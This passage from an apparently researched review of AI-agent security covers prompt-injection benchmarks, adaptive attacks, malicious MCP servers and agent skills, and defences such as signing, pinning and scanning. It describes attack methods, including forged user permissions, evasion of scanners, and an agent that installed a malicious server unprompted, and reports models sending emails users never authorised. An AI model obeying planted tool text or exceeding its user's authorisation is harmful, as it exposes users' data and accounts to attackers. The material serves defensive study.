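- smolagents, at 34.4 percent, presents tools to the model as program code. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this sidesteps safety training based on the usual format.

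None of the 12 checked the content of tool descriptions, and the vendors to whom the researchers reported problems rejected all five reports.

The study's limits mostly make the attacks look weaker than they could be. The scenarios follow published techniques and were the same for every model, so a low success rate may mean that a model saw similar attacks in training. Nobody revised an attack after it failed. Each run had a single user request, which leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation.

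The excluded errors matter less, since counting them all as failed attacks would lower the overall rate to 22.4 percent and counting them all as successes would raise it to 24.9 percent. The range for Claude Fable 5 is wider, from 0.4 to 13.5 percent, but its errors came from the provider's content filter, which stopped the runs before the model produced any output. Those runs lost no data, but they show that the filter protected the model in addition to its training.

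### Training and screening

Developers can train a model to resist injection by showing it inputs with planted instructions and rewarding answers that carry out the user's request instead. Meta's SecAlign, for example, uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers to the same input more probable. Here the better answer ignores the planted text and the worse one obeys it.

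A screening classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. The application can then remove the text, stop the run or warn the user. Developers can add a classifier to an existing product without retraining the main model, but they have to choose how suspicious a text must look before the classifier acts. If a classifier flags 1 percent of harmless messages, an assistant that reads 200 harmless messages a day will have two false alarms daily on average.

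From outside, a model's trained resistance can be hard to distinguish from a provider's filter. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in different ways. Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was declining. Fable 5 returned nothing in 52 percent of the prompt-injection resistance tests, which looks more like a block than a decision by the model. The difference matters to anyone who uses the same model through a service with other filters, because the model keeps its trained resistance there but may lose the original provider's filter.

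Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested both defences against a kind of text neither was designed for. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to a user whose assistant could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one, the sender claimed that the user or the organisation had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, the sender only remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither email contained anything like "ignore your instructions".

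Two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely distinguish the two versions. Their AUROC scores, which give the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, were 0.43 and 0.59. Guessing would score 0.5. The test is hard because a classifier that sees only the email can't tell whether the claim in it is true, so the result is better evidence against screening messages in isolation than against these two products. The detectors that missed ContextLeak's descriptions had a similar problem, because those descriptions contained no explicit command.

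When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54.0 percent of cases if the email claimed authority and 49.8 percent if it did not. The version with SecAlign training did worse, replying in 88.2 and 85.1 percent of cases respectively. The false claim of authority made little difference to either model, so most of these errors came from the models doing more than the user asked rather than from being deceived. The system prompt contributed, because it included an instruction to send emails directly whenever appropriate.

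SecAlign also made the model worse at reporting attacks. Given about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, neither version sent anything. But when the user asked for suspicious content to be flagged, the original model flagged 89.8 percent of the attacks and the SecAlign version only 54.6 percent. A model trained to ignore planted text may keep ignoring it even when the user wants it reported. These results cover one open model and one training method, and they do not show that the training of the newest commercial models has the same side effects.

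### Results for the newest models

The newest models resist injection much better than those of a year earlier, though none of them is immune. The security company PromptArmor tested 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, into which it had inserted attacks modelled on those its own researchers had discovered. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports these success rates, among others:

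| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The ranking does not include the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain, although Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. The attacks did not specifically target tool descriptions.

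Other tests rank the leading models differently. According to the German IT firm ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed in 8.5 percent of indirect injection tests, compared with 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5. PromptArmor ranked GPT-6 Astra ahead of Opus 5. Anyone choosing between the two models based on a few percentage points would therefore pick a different one depending on which results they used.

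The figures are more consistent in showing that developers have made much more progress against direct injection than against indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. That is one failure in 10,000 direct attacks, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks.

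Anthropic has also reported steady gains. It said that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result up to then on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8, according to the Fable 5 system card as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

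### Attackers who adapt

Fixed tests are no substitute for adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly against a particular defence. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's approval. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode that gave the model no harmful instructions. It succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

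Both results can be correct. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent for scenarios of the same kind, but it sets no upper limit for other kinds of attack.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian automated the adaptation of attacks. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both as the email assistant and as the attacker, which knew the assistant's system prompt. The attacker wrote an email, and a third model judged how close the email had come to getting an unauthorised reply and why it had failed. The attacker then tried again. They ran this loop three times for each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per run.

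The unrevised emails had succeeded in one scenario in 150, or 0.67 percent of cases. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7 percent, most often by making it look as if the user had given permission in an earlier message. The researchers then sent the best emails, unchanged, to other models. These emails succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases, against GPT-5.2 in 89.3 percent and against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 percent, so an attacker does not need to practise on the victim's own model.

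Success here meant only that the assistant sent an email the user had not authorised, and the system prompt told the assistant not to ask first. All of these models are also older than those at the top of PromptArmor's ranking. Even so, changing only the emails raised the success rate from 0.67 to 96.7 percent, with the same model, tool and user request.

### Attackers who repeat

An attacker can also simply try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

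1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1.5 percent of the time, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53 percent. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4 percent, the chance is about 18 percent. An attacker can easily make 50 attempts by sending invitations in bulk, or by writing a tool description that an agent reads at the start of every conversation.

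However, the attempts may not be independent. Suppose 1.5 percent of an attacker's texts always work on a given agent and the others never do. The average success rate is still 1.5 percent, but sending the same text 50 times gains nothing. Shaikh and Montaruli's data are much closer to this case than to independence. When they repeated the whole experiment, 93.5 percent of the runs had the same outcome as before. If every run had been an independent draw with a 22.9 percent chance of success, only about 65 percent would have matched. The difference is partly because some models are much weaker than others, but chance evidently played a small role once the model, framework and scenario were fixed.

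VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99 percent by the 25th, but it was 78.6 percent after 200 attempts, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

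Dependence between attempts helps the defender against an attacker who keeps sending the same text, but it also means that a text that has worked once will probably work again on other people with the same setup. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure can exceed the 53 percent, as the adaptive experiment showed.

### The argument that agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training cannot close the remaining gap for some attacks. They apply contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

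Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who is asking and what the user has agreed to. It does not depend on whether the text contains an instruction.
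2. The agent knows some of these facts only from claims that it cannot check before it acts.
3. An attacker can make the same claims when they are false, without contradicting anything the agent has checked.
4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes.

Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and invented by an attacker in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays, given what it observes. By the fourth premise, *p* is the same in both situations. The agent wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more. Training can change *p*, but it can't lower both error rates at once.

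The proof is valid, and its first premise has independent support. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted false data instead of instructions and got several current products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to take harmful actions. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still be vulnerable to such attacks.

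How far the proof applies to real agents depends on its second and third premises. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment. They expect such situations to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This forecast is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

The argument applies only when a legitimate situation looks the same as the attack, which excludes many poisoned tool descriptions. A calculator never has a legitimate need for the user's SSH key, for example, so an agent loses nothing by always refusing such a request. The 49.7 percent success rate against Amazon Nova Pro therefore reflects a weakness that other companies have largely trained away, at least for published attacks. The argument does apply to ContextLeak's descriptions, because some legitimate tools work better with the whole conversation.

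Verification is the most direct reply, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept it. If a trusted source tells the agent whether the approval is real, the two situations no longer look the same and the proof does not apply. The agent could ask the user, check a cryptographic signature or look up the approval in the company's records. Verification seems especially suited to the attack that worked best in their own experiment, a forged message from the user, since the application knows which messages the user typed into it. But they argue that each method verifies only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

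A further reply is that paying a fraudulent request and holding up a genuine one rarely cost the same. Suppose one in 1,000 such refund requests is fraudulent and wrongly holding up a genuine one wastes £5 of somebody's time. Refusing to pay without confirmation is then the better policy whenever a fraud would cost more than £4,995. An agent that follows this policy is less convenient, but it resists the attack. The argument rules out an agent that is fully autonomous, never wrongly refuses and never pays an attacker.

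Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's other experiments also suggest that many current failures are avoidable. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained a task that the user had authorised and a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user said that external messages needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote to the outsider, while GPT-5.2 did so in 12 percent of cases.

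## Third-party tools as a software supply chain

A software supply chain is everything external that a program depends on, including the libraries its developers reuse, the people who maintain them, and the registries that distribute them. An attacker who compromises one part of the chain can reach everyone who depends on it. MCP servers have a supply chain too, since users install many of them as packages from public registries.

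Skills are the other common way to extend an agent. A skill is a folder containing written instructions for the agent, in a file named `SKILL.md`, and often helper scripts. It runs on the user's own machine with all the user's permissions (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and within three months community registries listed more than 98,000 of them.

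### How far the comparison holds

A third-party tool resembles a software library in the ways that matter most to an attacker. It comes from a stranger, people choose it largely by its name and popularity, and its publisher can release a new version after someone has reviewed the old one. Defences developed for libraries, such as version pinning, signing and scanning, therefore apply at least in part.

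The comparison with software libraries fails in two ways. A library does harm only when its code runs, whereas a tool can also do harm through text that the model reads. And a company can keep using the copy of a library that it reviewed, but a remote MCP server runs on the publisher's machines, so the publisher can replace both the code and the descriptions between conversations.

A skill named `money-radar` shows both differences. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. The skill offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always use the referral links in that list. The publisher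 could change the agent's recommendations by editing the list, without releasing a new version of the skill. Unit 42 described the harm as biased advice, which scanners for malicious programs are not designed to flag.

### Rug pulls and the postmark-mcp package

The rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported finding in real use, an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, changed its code. (npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages.)

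Postmark, an email-sending service, offers an MCP server on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, someone copied that server and published it on npm under the same name. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the publisher. Postmark said it had not published its own server on npm before the incident, so a developer who looked there would have found no official package to compare with the imitation.

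The harm came entirely from the server's code, which added an extra recipient after the agent wrote an ordinary call to send an email. A user who read every tool description and checked every call would have noticed nothing wrong.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that these represented 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but only the downloads were measured. Paubox, a secure email provider, reported 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, though the number of users may be lower because one developer can download a package many times.

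ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. The case therefore doesn't illustrate Koi's warning about tools that behave well for months before turning malicious. The fifteen harmless versions released in those two days may still have made the package look established.

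When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would keep copying emails until their owners removed them.

### Malicious publishers and look-alike names

The largest documented campaign took place on ClawHub. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and other popular tools. Seventeen were advertised as connecting the agent to Google services such as Gmail and Calendar.

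Most of these skills worked in the same way. Their professional-looking documentation listed a helper program as a prerequisite. Windows users were instructed to download it in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside. Mac users were instructed to paste in a terminal command that installed Atomic Stealer, a commercially sold program that collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code did the damage in these cases, but it ran only if the user or the agent followed the written instructions.

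Koi did not report the number of victims. It sent ClawHub the list for removal, but by 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700 in the marketplace. ClawHub then began to screen skills with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner.

Even with screening in place, ClawHub failed to block five malicious skills that Unit 42 found between February and May. One passed the automated audit although it contained the same kind of false prerequisite as the original campaign. Another had 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), in June the European Union's computer emergency team described another skill, "DeepSeek-Claw", that tricked both developers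 and agents into running malicious installation steps.

Some attackers rely on names that people will mistake for others. Koi's 341 skills included 29 whose names were variants of ClawHub's own, such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`. The npm package `mcp-server-postgres` imitated an official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database by dropping the publisher's name from the start of the package name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a script that ran automatically during installation and sent out the name of the user's computer, among other data. The attack used only code and was over before any agent could read the tool's description. The database doesn't record how many people installed the package.

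### Hijacked accounts and permissive registries

An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account does not need to give a malicious package a deceptive name. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, one phishing email let an attacker compromise more than 18 npm packages in early September 2025. These were ordinary libraries, which do harm through their code when compromised, but the same method would work against the maintainer of any MCP server on npm. Following the usual advice to install only from well-known publishers would not prevent such an attack.

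Attackers have less need to hijack a registry that already accepts malicious packages. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that nine of 11 MCP registries had accepted a malicious test package submitted by researchers. The experiment had no victims. OX Security recommended installing servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's official MCP registry.

### Honest software with weak protection

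To start an MCP server on the user's machine, a host runs a command that it reads from a configuration file. OX Security's main finding was that the official software kits, whose publishers meant no harm, run whatever command they find there, even if it has nothing to do with MCP. The kits return an error if no server starts, but by then the command has run.

This is harmless as long as only the machine's owner can edit the configuration. But some web applications let visitors add their own MCP servers, and a visitor could then run any command on the application's computers. OX Security ran commands this way on six live platforms. It also listed ten vulnerable products, three of which had a fix when it published its findings.

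In nine of the ten, the attacker supplied the command or configuration more or less directly. The exception was the code editor Windsurf. OX Security planted instructions on a web page, and Windsurf's agent responded by adding a malicious server to its own configuration, which ran immediately without the user's approval. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to install a malicious tool, as well as use a malicious tool to deliver a prompt injection. All of these were demonstrations, and OX Security reported no victims.

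The company asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to fix the problem in the official kits. The kits could let developers define a list of permitted commands, or require them to set an option that marks the function as dangerous. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying that developers were responsible for checking the input.

Anthropic is right that this function is meant to start programs, and a general-purpose kit can't know which programs a given application needs. That is a reason not to impose a fixed filter, but the kit could still include a warning that developers cannot overlook. Leaving each developer to solve the problem also worked poorly. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX Security bypassed this in a single step by passing its own command as an argument to a permitted one. OX Security's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable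 servers is less informative, since the danger depends on whether an outsider can influence the configuration.

A more basic weakness is that some servers answer anyone who contacts them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100, all but one were MCP servers.

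| How the server checks who is calling | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, a standard by which users grant an application access to their accounts | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone on the internet could use the tools on the 3,233 open servers. Most of those that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. It let any visitor retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, telephone numbers and postal addresses. The owner's mistake caused the exposure, and no malicious code or text was involved. Zhou and colleagues reported the problem to the affected party but did not say whether anyone else had found the records first.

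*Exposed by Design*, an audit published in August 2026, found that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, though some of these were protected by a token or key. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' survey is 69.55 percent. More seriously, the audit found that servers offered 687 tools for running system commands without requiring any credentials.

The survey found that 40.55 percent of servers are open to strangers. Shaikh and Montaruli cite this figure as evidence that malicious servers are a realistic threat, but it does not measure that threat, because tool poisoning depends on what a server's publisher writes.

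### Counting malicious skills

Researchers have looked for malicious publishers more systematically among skills, and their estimates differ widely. In addition to the studies by Koi and by Liu and colleagues, *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 from three marketplaces.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | How the researchers decided |
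|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audited the whole marketplace and validated each finding |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | about 0.3% | Flagged 620 automatically, then reviewed them by hand |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, then reviewed them by hand |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% | Flagged skills automatically, reviewed a sample, and counted here only those that hid their purpose |

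Much of the difference is due to a few prolific attackers. One campaign produced 98 percent of Koi's cases, and one attacker produced 54.1 percent of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and likewise concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. Publishing a hundred copies of a skill takes an attacker little effort, so these shares measure attackers' activity more than users' risk. Estimating that risk would require knowing how often people installed each skill.

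Liu and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to judge the written instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as connecting to an undocumented address. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

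The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the unconfirmed candidates would include almost 80 more attacks. Another 93.2 percent of the rechecked skills contained triggers that did not fire within each run's 60-second limit, so their behaviour remained unknown.

The study also gives the best available answer to whether malicious skills do harm through code or through text. Of the 632 flaws in the 157 skills, 84.2 percent were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5 percent in scripts. But a command to download and run a program counts as text if it appears in `SKILL.md`. When the flaws were sorted by what they did, only 33.1 percent were attacks through instructions, such as overriding safety rules or hiding directives. The most common single type was downloading and running outside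 code. Attackers had mostly put familiar malware in a new kind of file, and *MalSkillBench* reached the same conclusion about its sample.

Some malicious skills used the agent itself. One skill in *MalSkillBench* registered a command that the agent would run at the start of every later session, so the attacker's code kept arriving even if the user never called the skill again.

### Who is supposed to stop it

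Shaikh and Montaruli had sent the five reports that vendors rejected to four organisations that make software for connecting agents to tools. The organisations gave these reasons:

- The maintainers of MCP's official kit, asked about rug pulls, replied that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls".
- LangChain, which makes the most widely downloaded of the frameworks tested, said that its library should pass on exactly what a server provides and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".
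- LangChain also rejected a second report, about a function that skips checks on the format of a tool's arguments, because the function worked as intended.
- Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that an attacker "must already control the MCP server", and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.
- The German company deepset said that users of its Haystack framework should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service. It agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

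These replies rest on the assumption that whoever installs a server has decided to trust it, and that the host will review what the agent then does. This is reasonable for a server on the user's own machine. Such a server can often run code with the user's permissions, so its publisher may have little to gain from a poisoned description.

The vendors' argument is much weaker for a remote server, because the publisher has no code on the user's machine and gains influence over the user's other tools through the description. Needing control of the server is also little obstacle to an attacker who published it. Shaikh and Montaruli object that the vendors assume a trust boundary that does not exist when tools come from strangers.

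Another problem with Deepset's advice is that users can't vet text they don't see. Even a user who reads a description has vetted only the version the server supplied that day. An ordinary outside service returns data to a program whose developer has already decided what to do with it, whereas a tool description goes to the model that makes that decision.

Reviewing calls would have helped in some known cases. In the WhatsApp attack, an attentive user could have noticed the unfamiliar phone number. Review would not have caught `postmark-mcp`, because the server added the extra recipient after the call. Trust and review are also not independent safeguards. As Model Context Protocol's maintainers note, a host might skip review for trusted servers only, so a user who trusts the wrong server may lose both.

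Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer of the system accepts responsibility. This fairly describes the replies, but the MCP specification does assign some responsibility. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and states that users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. A draft of the July 2026 version keeps both principles and states that the protocol itself cannot enforce them. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on host developers, and no mechanism checks that they meet it. The current specification's page on tools is less strict and only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call.

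Outside the MCP project, the non-profit OWASP publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its MCP Top 10 includes tool poisoning as the third entry, but following the list is voluntary.

The US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance warns that adoption has outpaced safeguards. TechInformed reports that the agency attributes much of the risk to how organisations implement the protocol, and lists weaknesses including poor access controls, inadequate approval procedures and limited logging. This puts the responsibility largely on those who build and run MCP systems, much as the specification does.

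*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise way to divide responsibility for preventing attacks. It assigns each kind of attack to the earliest point at which someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, with a second point as a fallback. Under this rule, responsibility differs across the cases above. Only the operator of an open server can require a password. A registry receives the code of each new version and could have compared version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` with the one before, whereas a host would have seen only normal calls. When a remote server changes its descriptions, a registry may not be involved, but the host receives both the old and new text. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that existing defences concentrate on individual tools and leave hosts and registries among the least protected parts of the system.

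## Checking tool definitions before and after approval

A host or registry can check who published a third-party tool, whether the tool has changed, whether its text contains planted instructions, and whether its code matches that text. Each check requires different information, and a malicious tool can pass any one of them.

| Question | Method | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the tool? | Verify a signature | The publisher's public key, or a service that vouches for the publisher |
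| Has it changed since approval? | Compare fingerprints of the definition | A stored fingerprint of the approved version |
| Does its text contain planted instructions? | Scan for fixed patterns, or ask a model | The definition |
| Does its code do what the text says? | Compare the description with the code | The source code |

### Signed definitions

A publisher signs a text with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding signatures to MCP through an extension called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It works as follows:

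1. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, arguments, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
2. The host obtains the publisher's public key from a source it trusts, such as a key registry.
3. When a server sends the definition, the host checks the signature. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
4. The user approves the tool, and the host stores the version number and a fingerprint of the definition.
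5. When the host next receives the definition, it compares the two. A new version number requires fresh approval. So does different text under the old number, which the host logs as tampering.

In a variant based on OAuth, an identity provider vouches for the publisher with a token tied to one version of the tool and its permissions. The provider can revoke the token if someone compromises the publisher.

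Signatures make impersonation difficult, and impersonation is mainly what Bhatt and colleagues mean by "tool poisoning". But signatures prove origin, not good intent. A malicious publisher can sign a poisoned description with its own key, and an attacker who steals an honest publisher's key can sign as that publisher. Rashidi adds that a validly signed description can still contain invisible characters.

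The publisher of the imitation Postmark server could not have signed it as Postmark, but could have signed it under another name. The signature would then have helped only if the person installing the package noticed that the signer was not Postmark.

Signing the definition also doesn't prevent the server's behaviour from changing. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its server starts searching the user's documents for financial files. They suggest adding a fingerprint of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. This would reveal a changed interface, but the wallpaper tool might steal the files without changing its interface.

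### Comparing definitions over time

The fingerprint in these schemes is a hash, a short value computed from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. Shaikh and Montaruli propose that frameworks store a hash of each tool's description and input schema when a server first lists it, and warn the user or reject the tool if a later hash differs. This practice, called pinning, needs no cooperation from publishers and would have exposed the WhatsApp rug pull.

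The tested frameworks request the list of tools at most once per session, so the hashes have to be kept between sessions. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but Rashidi points out that this message only prompts the host to fetch the new list. It does not require the host to ask the user for approval again, and a malicious server does not have to send it.

A hash does not protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. It also cannot detect a change in a remote server's behaviour if the description stays the same. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) staged such a change with a scripted agent, and the attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning. For a package on the user's own machine, the host could hash the code as well. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` would have changed that hash, but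 every legitimate update changes it too.

Pinning creates a lot of work for users because honest updates also change tool definitions. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers, using 604 releases published between January 2025 and September 2026. Pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 re-approvals of existing tools, an average of about 3.5 per upgrade overall and 8.3 for third-party servers. A host could show all the changes from one upgrade on a single screen, but the user would still have to read them.

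Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new input schema might let the agent do more than before. In version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, for example, the tool for running commands gained an argument that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the change would have passed a compatibility check, but a safety rule written for one shell may not be adequate for another.

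Their rule compares the values that the old and new schemas accept, and requires the user's re-approval if the new one accepts anything extra or the comparison is inconclusive. It would have required 645 re-approvals, about a third as many as full pinning. The number is lower partly because the rule ignores descriptions, so it would have missed the WhatsApp rug pull. To catch poisoned descriptions, a host has to compare the text too. In this sample, the re-approvals would then include 807 in which only a description or title had changed.

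### Scanning the text

Unlike a signature or a hash, a scan can find malicious instructions in a new tool description, using only its text. The simplest scanners look for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three checks and ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

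| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text (Base64 or hexadecimal) | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

The instruction patterns accounted for every detection. The check for encoded text found nothing because the attacks used ROT13, a simple letter substitution it did not look for. Some of the 25 missed scenarios put the malicious text outside the description, for example in a tool's results, where this scanner did not look. Others phrased it as a policy, built it around a file path, used another language or hid it in invisible characters.

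Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Pattern matching can detect such a reference but cannot distinguish a helpful one from the kind used in the WhatsApp attack.

These rates would produce far more false alarms than detections if poisoned descriptions are rare. Suppose 1 description in 1,000 is poisoned and the scanner catches 44.4 percent of those (20 of 45) while flagging 7.2 percent of honest ones (9 of 125). Among 100,000 descriptions:

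- 100 are poisoned, and the scanner flags about 44 of them;
- 99,900 are honest, and the scanner flags about 7,193 of them.

Only 44 of the 7,237 flagged descriptions, or about 0.6 percent, are malicious. For half of the flagged descriptions to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7.2 percent to about 0.04 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1 in 1,000 rate is assumed and the study measured detection per scenario rather than per description. Its 45 scenarios contained 95 descriptions, some of them harmless.

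Scanning has not become reliable even with language models, which can judge meaning as well as wording. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, tested several detectors on 377 poisoned tools and 126 benign ones. The small model Qwen3-8B, when asked whether a description contained an injection, flagged every poisoned tool but also 91.3 percent of the benign ones. PromptArmor, a detection method that shares its name with the security company, flagged only 1.6 percent of the benign tools but missed 60.7 percent of the poisoned ones. A stronger model might do better than Qwen3-8B, but an attacker can revise a description until it passes a known detector, a process Li and colleagues automated.

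### Comparing the description with the code

A scanner that reads only the description cannot tell whether an unusual requirement is genuine. Song and colleagues therefore look for the requirement in the tool's code, using two prompts:

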